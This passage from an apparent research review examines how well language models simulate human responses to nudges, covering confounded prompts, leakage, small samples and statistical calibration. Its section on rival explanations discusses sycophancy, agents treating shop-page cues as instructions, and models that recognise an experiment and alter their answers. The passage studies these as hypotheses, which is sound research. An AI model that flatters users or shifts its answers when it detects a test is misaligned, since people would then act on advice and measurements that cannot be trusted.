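Some of the variation in effect errors is probably noise in the human data. Each country had one control group for all 11 interventions, so an unusual control group would shift all 11 measured effects together and make the model look inaccurate there. Li and Ji shuffled the responses within each country and outcome and concluded that the composition of the data alone was unlikely to explain why the two kinds of error were distributed so differently.

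Li and Ji tested two prompts, one that gave GPT-4o-mini real answers from similar people and one that instructed it to reason from values. The prompts made its answers more realistic mainly in rich countries and in those with more internet access and less inequality, where the improvement was 0.6 to 2.0 points larger. The accuracy of the predicted effects did not follow this pattern, so making the answers equally realistic in every country might not make the predicted effects equally accurate.

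### Measuring individual responses in people

Researchers can also use human data alone to estimate who responds to a nudge. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, did this in a field experiment with 233 students in Beijing dormitories. A language model wrote some of the nudges but did not simulate anyone. For five weeks, students received a report on their electricity and hot-water use as text, as an image, or as an image with personal suggestions from the model. Rooms that received the suggestions used 0.56 kilowatt-hours less electricity per day than those that received text.

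Li and colleagues estimated individual effects with meta-learners, statistical methods that predict each person's outcome under every condition and subtract one prediction from another. The formula for simulated people uses the same subtraction, but g now comes from the recorded consumption of students who received the nudges rather than from what a language model learned in training.

The personal suggestions were predicted to benefit 77 percent of the students who received them. The predicted electricity savings were largest among students with stronger pro-environmental attitudes and more money to live on. A university could use such results to decide which students to send the suggestions to, but the results are based on few people. After exclusions, 169 students remained in the electricity analysis, so the quarter with the largest predicted savings in the third group was probably about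 14 students. Li and colleagues also report that electricity use rose persistently for 6.5 percent of students with personal suggestions (about 3 of 46) and 16.3 percent of those with text reports (about 7 of 43).

### Why group differences need such large samples

Suppose an experiment divides N people equally between a nudge and a control condition, and they make a yes-or-no choice with shares near 50 percent. The standard errors are then approximately

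average effect: 1/√N

difference in effect between two equal groups: 2/√N

The standard error of the difference between two equal-sized groups' effects is twice that of the average effect. Each group contains half the people, which multiplies the standard error of its effect by √2, and subtracting one group's effect from the other's multiplies it by √2 again. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so an experiment needs four times the sample to detect a group difference as large as the average effect.

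Differences between groups are usually smaller than the average effect. If a default adds 12 points in one group and 6 in the other, the average effect is 9 points and the difference between the groups is 6. An experiment would need about 970 people to detect the average effect reliably, and about 8,700 to detect the difference.

The Columbia default experiment had 600 people, enough to detect the 25-point effect for green energy. But if they were split into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference in effect between the groups would be about 8 points. If the default moved younger people by 30 points and older people by 20, the experiment would probably not detect that 10-point difference. The human data could then appear to contradict a twin study that predicted both effects perfectly and to support one that predicted 25 points for everyone.

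This may be one reason research on people has not established who is easiest to nudge. Halimeh and colleagues cite experiments in which thinking style or cognitive ability changed the effect of a nudge, and another in which people were about equally easy to nudge, regardless of how they were thinking.

Simulating more respondents would not help, because the noise comes from the human data. The 126 government trials that DellaVigna and Linos analysed averaged about 180,000 participants each. A trial of that size could detect a difference of one to two points between two equal groups, if its records include the characteristics that define the groups.

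## Explanations of why models and people respond differently

Models sometimes react more strongly to nudges than people do and sometimes less, so a complete explanation must cover both. In the basket game, several models accepted every default, while people declined some. The digital twins showed only a small part of the default effect that people showed for green energy.

How to fix the problem depends on its cause. Researchers can write new questions if a model is repeating published results, or change the prompt if it misleads the model. If the behavior comes from training, users can do little except measure it.

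### Jam as a treat or a staple

Sun and colleagues ran the most direct test of how models arrive at their choices. They put together about 140,000 product questions to compare 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a theory of human choice that Bordalo and colleagues published in 2026. Andrei Shleifer worked on both the theory and the test. The study tests whether context changes a model's choices through the same process as in people. This is a more basic question than how models respond to decoys or defaults, and the product questions contain neither.

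According to the theory, a shopper first sorts a purchase into a category. An organic farm shop brings to mind earlier treats, while a convenience store brings to mind earlier purchases of staples. The category then determines how much weight the shopper gives to quality and to price. The value of a jar of jam is

u = αQ·q − αP·p

Here q is the jar's quality, p is its price, and αQ and αP are the weights on quality and price. Suppose a standard jar costs $3 and has a quality of 4 out of 10, while a fancy jar costs $6 and has a quality of 7. In the farm shop, the weights might be 0.6 on quality and 0.4 on price. The fancy jar is then worth 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 6 = 1.8 and the standard jar 1.2, so the shopper buys the fancy one. In the convenience store, the weights might be 0.4 on quality and 0.6 on price. The fancy jar is then worth −0.8 and the standard jar −0.2, so the shopper buys the standard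 one.

Sun and colleagues used 100 products without brand names, each in five versions from budget to luxury, and had the models choose between neighbouring versions. Most questions began with a remark by the shopper. In the indulgent remarks, the shopper had earned a small treat, was paying with a gift card, or was browsing staff picks. In the practical counterparts, the shopper had no special reason to buy, was paying from a regular bank account, or was browsing a page sorted by price. Two other pairs of remarks were about the reason for shopping and what the shopper was focusing on.

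Every model chose the premium product more often after indulgent remarks than after practical ones, on average more than twice as often. The remark about a treat had the largest effect, raising the premium share by 248 percent over its practical counterpart, and the one about a gift card had the smallest, at 36 percent.

Sun and colleagues measured the weights by raising the premium product's price in steps until it had doubled and, separately, making its description slightly better or worse. They did this for the 10 models whose token probabilities they could read. If models work as the theory says people do, an indulgent remark should make them more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price. The table shows how often this happened across the 50 combinations of model and remark. The last column gives the shares expected if each change were equally likely to go either way.

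| Change after an indulgent remark | Combinations | By coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights change as the theory predicts | 26% | 25% |
| Only one does | 62% | 50% |
| Neither does | 12% | 25% |

The models therefore changed both weights in the predicted direction about as often as would be expected by chance. Their choices still depended on price and quality. On average, doubling the premium product's relative price lowered its share by 15 percentage points, and doubling its relative quality raised its share by 44 points.

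The models behaved as if they sorted purchases into categories. Sun and colleagues put eight example questions before a question that had no remark. The models chose the premium product 49 percent of the time when all eight examples had practical remarks, and 74 percent when all eight had indulgent ones. The examples included no answers for the models to copy. Remarks influenced a model most when it had no clear preference without them. Sun and colleagues conclude that context leads models to human-like choices through a different mechanism than the one in people.

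This conclusion is plausible, but the test of the weights is stricter than the formula requires. A shopper will switch to the fancy jar if the weight on quality rises relative to the weight on price, even if both rise. For example, weights of 0.9 and 0.8 make the fancy jar worth 1.5 and the standard jar 1.2. A model that moved from 0.4 and 0.6 to these weights would fail the test because it had become more sensitive to price. Some of the 62 percent may be such cases.

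A more basic limitation is that no people answered these questions. The comparison with people relies on the theory and on earlier studies that used similar remarks. If people given the same 100 products also failed to change both weights, the difference between models and people would disappear.

Neither greater model size nor reasoning reliably reduced the effect of context. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones, but the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive on average than the largest Qwen 3 model. Reasoning before answering significantly increased the effect in two of the four Qwen 3 models and did not reduce it in the others. It made all four change both weights as predicted, but only for the remark that states the shopper's focus most openly.

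If limited attention explained the models' sensitivity to context, as it may for people, more capable models should be less sensitive, but the frontier models were the most sensitive. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may infer what a user wants from the context, which may explain this result. In the prompt, the shopper makes the remark and then asks, "Which option should I choose?" A good assistant should recommend a cheaper product to someone who says they are "just making a practical choice". The small effect of the gift card fits this idea, because how shoppers pay reveals little about what they want.

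### When a prompt changes more than the treatment

A simulated experiment can also go wrong because the model changes things the researcher meant to hold constant. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, show this with prices. When an experimenter randomly assigns people to see a high or a low price, the two groups have the same incomes and shopping habits on average, and the shop's other prices stay the same. In a simulation, the model has to fill in the shopper's income and the shop itself, and it can base them on the price it was given.

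Gui and Toubia took 40 supermarket products, varied each price from zero to twice the regular price, and had GPT-4o mini fill in details that the prompt left blank. When the product's price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for a competing brand, a higher price at the shopper's last purchase, and a later expiry date. These are reasonable guesses about real shops, where a high price often means an expensive shop. But they confound an experiment on the effect of price alone, meaning that other things that affect the outcome change along with the price.

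Suppose each extra dollar on a pack of cola lowers the share of people who buy it by 6 points, and each extra dollar on the competing brand raises that share by 5. If a shop raises only the cola's price by $2, its share falls by 12 points. If the model assumes that the competing brand has become $1.60 more expensive too, that adds back 8 points, and the simulated share falls by only 4. In general, if Y is the outcome, D is the price, U is everything else that affects Y, and Y = βD + U, then

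simulated effect per dollar = β + Cov(U, D) / Var(D)

The last term is the average change in U for each extra dollar. Random assignment makes it zero, apart from chance variation. In the example, β is −6 and the last term is 4, so the simulated effect is −2 points per dollar.

Gui and Toubia compared the simulation with a survey of about 1,000 Americans. The people surveyed bought less as the price rose. The simulated shoppers bought most at mid-range prices and less at both high and low ones, even when the analysis left out a price of zero. The inferred expiry dates may help explain the drop at low prices, since shoppers have good reason to avoid milk that is about to go off. Gui and Toubia did not test whether those dates caused the drop.

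A prompt that mentions a price of $10 could describe a shop that happens to charge $10 or an experimenter who has just set the price to $10. The two cases have different correct answers, and no model can give both in response to the same words, so a better model would not necessarily solve this problem.

Filling in the missing details can help, but it can also distort the simulated choices. Adding demographics helped somewhat. When Gui and Toubia also fixed the competing brand's price at $8.26, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost that much or less and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't know what the other brand costs. In another test, the average error in the simulated purchase rates fell from 22.5 to 9.7 points when the researchers added a measure of how easily a person spends money to the 14 demographic facts in the prompt. The error rose again to about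 19 points as they added risk aversion, financial literacy, personality and other traits.

They recommend fixing this by telling the model about the experiment. In their revised prompt, they explain that a survey draws the price at random from a stated range, and that each customer sees only one price and doesn't know this. The table shows the average error in predicted purchase rates, in percentage points. The trained versions of GPT-4o mini learned from people's answers about some product types and then made predictions for others.

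| Version of GPT-4o mini | Design hidden | Design explained |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Trained on survey answers | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Trained on survey answers and unrelated Amazon purchases | 23.3 | 12.0 |

In the last two rows, the design was either hidden or explained in both the training and the test. Explaining it helped every OpenAI model that Gui and Toubia tested, by anywhere from 1 to more than 60 percent. It helped most when the training data included irrelevant purchases. But the untrained model still did poorly with the explanation, and with the original prompt it did worse than guessing 50 percent for every product and price.

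The comparison is also confounded, because the revised prompt changes the model's role as well as telling it about the design. The original prompt tells the model that it is a customer, while the revised one tells it that it is an expert in predicting customer behavior. Either change could have reduced the error. A prompt that made the model an expert without mentioning the random price would separate the two effects.

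Researchers who explain the design give up blinding, which means not telling participants what an experiment is testing. Blinding stops people from giving the answers they think the researcher wants, and it keeps the choice realistic. In a decoy experiment, researchers would have to explain that some customers see an additional, inferior product. This closely describes the attraction effect, so a model might just repeat the textbook result.

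Confounding can also affect simulated defaults. If a prompt mentions that the greener electricity supplier is preselected, the model may simulate a customer who lives where most people care about the environment. Real people can also draw conclusions from a default, such as that the greener supplier is recommended. Those conclusions are part of the default's effect, but a default can't change which people the experimenter assigned to see it.

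Confounding is unlikely to be the main reason for the digital twins' errors, because the model has 500 of the person's earlier answers and so has much less to invent about them. It could still invent details about the supplier. Confounding matters even less when a model chooses for itself or a user, since there is no imaginary person whose traits need to stay the same.

### What the rival explanations predict

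Researchers have proposed several other explanations, and more than one may be true. The table shows what each would imply if it were the only cause.

| Explanation | New and published material | Defaults and suggestions | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | known effects appear mainly in published material | published result | published result |
| Instruction tuning | little difference | stronger effect after tuning | stronger effect after tuning |
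| Sycophancy | little difference | model follows them too readily, above all if they seem to come from the user | little or no effect |
| Cue treated as an instruction | little difference | model follows them too readily, above all if they are worded as requests | little or no effect |
| No effort costs | little difference | weaker effect than in people | probably weaker effect than in people |

Decoys help separate these explanations because a decoy doesn't recommend anything. A model that wants to please the user, or that obeys whatever it reads, has no reason to choose the $1.80 beer just because the menu also lists a worse one. Neither tendency can explain why adding a third nurse changed GPT-4's choice between the other two. Nor can they explain an experiment by Bösch (2025), which Halimeh and colleagues cite, in which a decoy influenced the product choices of agents that operate a web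 browser.

Leakage is the best explanation for the twins' response to the organ-donation default. It can't explain why models overreact, because a model that had only memorised a result should show an effect of about the published size. People's behavior in the basket game had been public since 2023, yet all the models that Cherep and colleagues first tested took early suggestions far more often than people did. The models' response to the product questions is also hard to attribute to memorised answers, because the questions were newly written. But the remarks in them came from published consumer research, so the models could have learned the general pattern.

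The 2023 decoy experiment gives some support to instruction tuning as an explanation, although Itzhak and colleagues later traced models' biases mainly to pretraining. They also found that repeating the same tuning with a different random seed could turn a bias score near zero into a much higher one, so comparing one base model with one tuned version can mislead. There is hardly any evidence either way for defaults and suggestions, because the basket game and web shop experiments used only tuned models. Tuning may also be a source of sycophancy and instruction-following rather than a competing explanation, since it trains a model to give answers people like and to do what they ask.

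Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of the truth. Cherep and colleagues suggest it as one possible cause of the models' sensitivity to nudges, but they did not test this hypothesis. It fits the results for early suggestions better than those for late ones. A suggestion that arrives after the model has picked a basket resembles a user questioning its answer, so a sycophantic model should often accept it, yet Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini accepted fewer late suggestions than people did. It is also unclear whom the model would be pleasing, since the suggestion comes from the game, and in a web shop the label comes from the seller.

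Researchers could test this by varying who makes the suggestion or by turning it into a question. In the basket game, "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" could become a question asking whether basket 6 is the best choice. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that rephrasing a user's statement as a question reduced sycophancy substantially more than instructing the model not to be sycophantic. If models followed the suggestion much less often when it was phrased as a question, sycophancy would be a more convincing explanation, although the same result would be expected if models treat the cue as an instruction.

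A model may also follow a cue because it reads the cue as part of its task. The line about basket 6 is worded as a request. In the grocery store experiment, Halimeh and colleagues told their agents to select their preferred products but also to "follow the instructions on the website carefully". An agent could take a preselected product as part of those instructions. Repeating the experiment without the line about following instructions would be an easy way to test this.

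The product questions provide some evidence against this explanation. The remark about what the shopper is focusing on is the closest to an instruction, but Sun and colleagues were surprised to find that it had only a moderate effect. The models responded most to the remark about a treat. These results fit better with models treating remarks as information about what the user wants, and using that information is less clearly a mistake.

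Models may respond less than people because choosing takes them no effort. This is the only one of these explanations that predicts a weaker response. People may keep a default because considering the alternatives takes time and attention. A model doesn't get tired or bored, so it lacks this reason, which fits the twins' weak response to the green-energy default. The same explanation may account for the twins showing no attraction effect, if people choose the target partly because it is easy to compare with the decoy. But the twins already chose the target so often that this is weak support.

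The grocery-store agents are a problem for this explanation, because they responded more strongly to the default than the people in the original experiment did. Saving effort may not have mattered much to those people either, since the ones who enjoy thinking hard were only slightly, and not consistently, less likely to follow the default.

However, a model that doesn't get tired can still think too little, because with reasoning turned off it does only limited computation before it acts. To check that their high-reasoning setting made a difference, Halimeh and colleagues had the models count letters in words, and accuracy rose from 80 to 99 percent. The same setting made the agents less likely to keep a default. Smaller models also followed defaults more than larger ones. If a product would otherwise be chosen half the time, the reported odds imply that preselecting it raises that to about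 94 percent for the smaller models and 82 percent for the larger ones. The customer satisfaction label affected the larger models more, raising the figure to about 99 percent, compared with about 95 percent for the smaller ones.

These results suggest that agents often keep a default because they have not compared the products, though the comparison by size was exploratory and covers only six models. Researchers could test this explanation by making the default harder to change. If people keep defaults to save effort, two more clicks should make them keep the preselected product more often. An agent that has compared the products and prefers the other one should still switch.

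## What a mismatch shows, and how to use predictions that are off

A predicted effect can differ from the measured one because the model is wrong, because the human experiment was too small, or because the model answered a different question from the one people saw. Each cause has a different remedy, so a researcher should identify the cause before rejecting the model or rewriting the prompt.

### Diagnosing a mismatch

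The human estimate is the easiest thing to check. Suppose a model predicts that a decoy will raise the target's share by 10 points, but an experiment with 600 people, half of whom see the decoy, finds a rise of 2 points. The standard error is about 4 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −6 to 10 points, and the experiment can't rule out the model's prediction.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* applies this check to two trials of cash payments, messages and other nudges to promote COVID-19 vaccination. One assigned 8,286 Swedish adults individually, and the other assigned 234 villages in Ghana. By resampling the human data, the researchers estimated how large an error chance alone could produce for a forecaster who knew the true effects. The limit was 3.5 percentage points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana. GPT-4o predicted that both cash payments in Ghana would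 lower vaccination by 4 to 6 points, but the measured effects were increases of 11 and 13 points. Its overall error in Ghana was 14.0 points, just within the limit, although its error for the smaller payment was too large to be explained by chance. A larger human sample would give a clearer answer. Repeating the experiment also shows whether the human result replicates, which Ariely's famous magazine decoy result did not.

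The model may also have answered a different question from the one people saw. Gui and Toubia found that when the prompt gave a higher price for a grocery product, the model treated the competing brand as more expensive too. Researchers can check for this with any nudge by having the model fill in details the prompt leaves open, as they did. If the answers differ with and without the nudge, the simulated experiment changed more than the nudge.

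The question itself may also be ambiguous. *UnexpectedParrots*, a tool for improving study designs, has 50 simulated participants reason through a questionnaire before answering. One question asked how often people had come across online content made or modified with AI. A simulated participant who knew little about AI answered "rarely" because they doubted they would recognise it, and one who knew a lot answered "often" because they thought they would. The question doesn't distinguish seeing AI content from noticing it. A model's reasoning can reveal different readings of a question, but only interviews with people show which reading they used.

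A mismatch can also arise because the model's starting point leaves little room for an effect. In the Swedish trial, a small open model, OLMo 2 7B, predicted that about 2 percent of people would get vaccinated whatever treatment they received. The digital twins had the opposite problem in the decoy experiment, since nearly all of them already chose the target without a decoy. A researcher can find either problem by comparing the control groups. In the decoy experiment, the researcher can then adjust the prices until the model chooses each product about half the time without a decoy, and see whether adding one has an effect.

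Another option is to give the model people's real starting opinions. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), simulated changes of opinion differed significantly from people's unless the model received realistic initial opinions. Even then, some models differed significantly.

If a gap remains after these checks, the model may lack whatever produces the effect in people. Researchers can test this by making that cause stronger or weaker, for instance by adding clicks to the process of leaving a default, and seeing whether the predictions change as people's behavior does. It is not enough for the predictions to change with the text of the intervention. The vaccination researchers trained four models on 87,680 records from other vaccination experiments and surveys. The models predicted that a payment of about $24 would change the Swedish vaccination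 rate by 45, 20, 8 and −5 percentage points, while the measured effect was 4.7. For three of the models, the wording of the treatment explained 61 to 72 percent of the variation in predictions, but only 0.2 percent of the variation in what people did.

Li and Ji suggest that some mechanisms are harder than others for a model to learn from text. In their climate data, predictions were more accurate for interventions based on social norms than for those that asked people to imagine a situation, such as writing a letter from their future self. They examined only three interventions closely, so this is still a hypothesis.

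Finally, the model's prediction may reflect the published literature instead of the population in question, as the twins' predictions probably did with the organ-donation default. To test this, a researcher can compare the prediction with both the published result and new data from the target population. The researcher can then reword the question or describe a different population. A model that predicts the published effect for every population is probably repeating the literature.

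### Diagnosing a match

A match can be just as misleading, again partly because of noise. When the vaccination researchers trained models on a pilot sample from the Swedish trial, the models' errors on the remaining participants were 2.3 to 3.0 points, well within the noise limit. But a forecast of no effect for any treatment had an error of 2.3 points. Before any such training, OLMo 2 7B also scored 2.3, the lowest error of the five untrained models, because it predicted almost no effect in a trial where most effects were small. A forecast of no effect is therefore a useful baseline for any model said to predict nudges.

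Leakage is harder to rule out. GPT-4o predicted that the Swedish payment would add 4.2 points, which matches the published estimate rather than the 4.7 points in the test data. The researchers treat this as possible leakage, but half a point is far too small a difference to distinguish leakage from coincidence.

The researchers could search OLMo 2's training data because its developers publish it. They found passages from the Swedish paper but none from the Ghanaian one. The models still failed to reproduce the Swedish results, so having a paper in the training data does not guarantee that a model will repeat its findings. Finding no passages does not rule out leakage either, because the search matches only exact wording and would miss a paraphrase. New experiments run after a model's training provide better evidence, but they are rare. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites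 a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios.

A prediction can also match the result without depending on the intervention. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, developed a test for this using clinical trials. A model predicts the difference between the treatment and comparison groups twice, once with a full description of the trial and once with the drug hidden. The score is

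interventional skill = 1 − (squared error with the drug shown / squared error with the drug hidden)

The score is the fraction by which knowing the drug reduced the squared error. Zero means that knowing the drug did not help. Across 878 comparisons, Claude Sonnet 5's predictions had 57 percent less squared error than a forecast that gave every trial the same average effect. With the drug hidden, they had 46 percent less. That left 43 percent of the error with the drug shown and 54 percent with it hidden, for a score of 1 − 43/54, or about 0.20. Most of the apparent accuracy came from knowing the disease, the outcome and the design.

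The model did use the drug information to some extent. When Koyun swapped the descriptions of the two groups, the sign of the prediction reversed in 86 percent of cases. The score may also understate how much the drug matters, because a model could guess the type of drug from the rest of the description 45 percent of the time. Leakage also remains possible. Another model, Llama 3.1, scored 0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.11 either way, on 217 comparisons from trials completed after its training data ended.

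A researcher could run the same test on a large collection of nudge experiments by hiding each nudge from the model but still describing the population and the outcome. If the predictions stayed equally accurate, they would be based on how large effects usually are in such settings, not on the particular nudge.

Two errors can also cancel out. In the Ghanaian pilot, the smaller payment appeared to raise vaccination by 22.4 points and the larger one to lower it by 6.9, mostly because of chance differences between villages. The models trained on this pilot saw village names in their prompts and learned which villages had high vaccination rates. That knowledge was of little use in other villages, so the models predicted much smaller effects of the smaller payment there. Two of the four models came closer to the measured effects than the pilot did, because their failure to generalise offset the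 pilot's errors. Checking a match separately by place, group or product can expose such cases, as the researchers did here by comparing predictions for villages inside and outside the pilot.

### Informal validation and statistical calibration

*This human study did not involve human subjects* contrasts two ways of using a model's imperfect predictions. In informal validation, which the paper calls heuristic, researchers trust a model in a new setting because its answers resembled people's in a related one. In statistical calibration, they collect some human answers in the new setting and use them to correct the model's.

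For informal validation to give a correct treatment effect, the model's errors must be unrelated to the treatment. Suppose a model's predictions are 3 points too high with a nudge and 3 points too low without it. The average error is zero, but the predicted effect is 6 points too large. The paper cites a simulation in which a model's labels were 90 percent accurate, but the 95 percent confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. The paper also requires that none of the relevant scenarios appeared in the training data. A researcher can sometimes check the training data, but checking whether the errors are related to the treatment requires the human answers that the simulation was meant to replace.

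Prediction-powered inference is a method of statistical calibration. Its simplest form estimates an average, such as the share of people who choose a product:

estimate = mean prediction in a large sample + mean of (human answer − prediction) in a small sample

Suppose a shop wants to know the effect of preselecting a product. It has descriptions of 20,000 customers, assigns half to each condition in a simulation, and has a model predict their choices. It also runs a real experiment with 200 other customers in each condition and has the model predict their choices too. The shop then has only predictions for the large sample, but both predictions and actual choices for the small one.

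| | Without the nudge | With the nudge | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction, large sample | 55% | 75% | 20 |
| Mean prediction, small sample | 56% | 74% | 18 |
| Real choices, small sample | 50% | 61% | 11 |
| Correction (real − predicted) | −6 | −13 | −7 |
| Corrected estimate | 49% | 62% | 13 |

The model alone predicts that the nudge adds 20 points. The real customers' choices give an unbiased estimate of 11 points, even without the correction. The model's predictions add information about how the small sample differs from the large one. They imply that the 200 customers who saw the nudge were 1 point less likely to choose the product than customers in general would be with the same nudge, so the method raises their measured share from 61 to 62 percent. They also imply that the 200 who didn't see the nudge were 1 point more likely to choose the product than customers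 in general would be without it, so the method lowers their share from 50 to 49 percent.

This works only if both samples come from the same population and the model receives a description of each person.

### When the gain is small

The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, shows how much the predictions help:

variance = (variance of predictions / N) + (variance of human − predicted / n)

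N is the size of the large sample and n the size of the small one. The first term almost disappears when N is large. The second is small only if the predictions track individual people's answers. If the predictions vary at random, the differences between human answers and predictions vary more than the answers themselves, and the estimate is less precise than one based on the human data alone.

A refined version avoids this by giving the predictions a weight, λ:

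estimate = human mean + λ × (mean prediction in large sample − mean prediction in small sample)

With λ = 1, this is the simple formula rearranged, and with λ = 0 the model's predictions have no effect. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that with the best weight and a very large N, the number of people needed falls by a fraction of about r², where r is the correlation between predictions and human answers. For a treatment effect, r is the correlation within each condition. The table applies this rule to the shop's experiment, assuming shares near 50 percent.

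| Correlation within each condition | Standard error with 200 people per condition | People per condition needed to match 200 without a model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 points | 200 |
| 0.2 | 4.9 points | 192 |
| 0.3 | 4.8 points | 182 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 points | 150 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 points | 38 |

The Columbia twins' average correlation with their human counterparts was about 0.2, which would save the shop about 8 people per condition.

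A model can predict the treatment effect perfectly without reducing the number of people a study needs. If it gave every customer a 50 percent chance of choosing the product without the nudge and a 61 percent chance with it, its predictions would not help identify which customers in each condition choose the product. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a thought experiment. Randomly reassigning the simulated answers among people in the same condition leaves every average and effect unchanged but removes all information about individuals. When the researchers reconstructed 12 behavioral studies with digital twins, the twins could reproduce average effects but provided little information about who differed from the average. Newer models and more detailed descriptions did not reliably reduce the number of people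 needed.

In the Swedish vaccination trial, GPT-4o's predicted vaccination rates were off by 10 to 16 percentage points, but it ranked people by likelihood of vaccination well enough that using its predictions was equivalent to adding 6 to 11 percent more participants. For the best trained model, the equivalent was 15 percent more, or about 250 people on top of 1,657. However, a standard regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines did almost as well. When the researchers replaced the trained models' predicted probabilities with simulated yes-or-no answers, the average gain fell from 10 percent to 2 percent.

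Other applications have produced similarly small gains. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes an application in which adding 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human decisions gave as much information as at most 11,275 human decisions. In the foreign policy experiments, Zhu and colleagues found an average error of 0.086 with the human data alone, 0.085 with weighted predictions and 0.100 with unweighted predictions. When the human sample contained too many people of a certain type, adding predictions reduced the error in only 41 percent of 120,000 simulated draws and increased it on average.

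Better experimental design can help far more than model predictions. In Ghana, where no model produced a detectable gain, the human outcomes used for the correction came from 45 whole villages. Spreading the same number of participants over about three times as many villages would have improved precision as much as measuring 2.7 times as many people in whole villages.

### Validation with and without measured effects

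The possible checks depend on what human data are available. Li and Ji propose a three-step framework. First, a researcher uses the same simulation to measure how realistic the simulated answers are and how accurate the predicted effects are. Next, the researcher identifies the outcomes, interventions and populations for which realism and accuracy diverge. Finally, the researcher looks for the cause by editing the intervention's text and checking whether attitudes and behavior are as closely related in the simulation as in people.

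The first step requires measured effects, which a researcher testing a new nudge does not have. Li and Ji therefore give different advice for three situations:

| Human evidence available | Advice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effects of the interventions | Choose models and prompts by their error in predicted effects, and calibrate the predictions if possible | The measured effects may be noisy |
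| Experiments on similar interventions | Calibrate against those experiments, or run a small pilot | The new intervention may work differently, and a small pilot is noisy |
| Neither | Edit the intervention and check that the predictions change in a sensible way | Sensible changes do not show that the predicted effects are accurate |

Small pilots can be seriously misleading. The Ghanaian pilot gave the wrong direction for the effect of the larger payment. In the third situation, a decoy that beats the target should not raise the target's share, so a model that predicts an increase fails the check. A model that passes could still predict that an ordinary decoy adds 20 points to the target's share when it adds only 2.

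Researchers who want to replace some of their human measurements can use Wang and colleagues' framework to test whether the twins match the average result, predict individual differences, and make up for missing human answers in samples of realistic size. They can also test whether a correction learned in one population holds in another. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) expresses a model's value as an equivalent number of human observations. For predictions from personal details, a model was worth about 20 observations for hourly wages and about 600 for home ownership. The method extends to treatment effects, so a company could use it to judge whether a model's prediction is worth more than a pilot within its budget.

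### Screening and substitution

Many researchers who reject simulated data as evidence about people still support using it to decide what to test. Zhu and colleagues argue that models predict the direction of effects well enough to select treatments for human experiments, which are expensive when they involve whole groups. Li and Ji also accept screening treatments by predicted direction and ranking, but find little support for replacing human experiments with simulated answers.

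Screening nudges with a model is less risky because a human trial follows, but most of the nudges selected for that trial may still not work. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites the replication by Cui and colleagues, in which models reproduced up to 81 percent of published main effects but also showed significant effects in up to 83 percent of cases where people had shown none. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed nudges work. A model with these rates would select about 8 of the 10 that work and 75 of the 90 that don't. About 10 percent of the selected nudges would work, the same as before screening.

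Statistical significance is a poor way to choose nudges from simulations, because a researcher can make almost any difference significant by generating more answers. Choosing the highest-ranked nudges makes more sense, since models are better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. But many nudges have effects close to zero, where predictions are least reliable.

Screening can also discard a nudge that would have worked, and nobody will notice if only the selected nudges are tested on people. Testing a few randomly chosen rejects as well would show how often this happens. *This human study did not involve human subjects* recommends that laboratories report how they used models to choose what to test, along with the human results, so that others can learn how reliable the rankings are.

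Supporters of substitution see the most value where human data are hard to get, and have proposed simulating small minorities and elites, people in the past, and respondents to questionnaires too long for anyone to finish. Errors are also hardest to detect in these cases. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) acknowledges that models' answers agree with people's in various experiments, but opposes replacing participants, partly because models can differ substantially from one another. When two models disagree, a researcher needs human data to know which one better matches people's answers.

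Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, also argue that simulations are not ready to stand in for people, though they expect better data, models and designs to help. They warn that a model may recognise an experiment and change its answers. This would be a particular problem for simulated decoy studies because their format is so familiar. Some of their other evidence is less relevant because it shows models performing tasks badly, such as often misdiagnosing patients or earning less than human traders, rather than failing to predict what people would do.

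Simulations can also be useful even when their answers are inaccurate. UnexpectedParrots uses them only to find questions that participants might misread, and leaves answering the questions to people. Twelve experienced researchers who tried it on their own studies found it useful, and its criticisms often matched problems they had discovered separately through pilots or interviews. The test was small and did not measure whether the revised studies produced better data.
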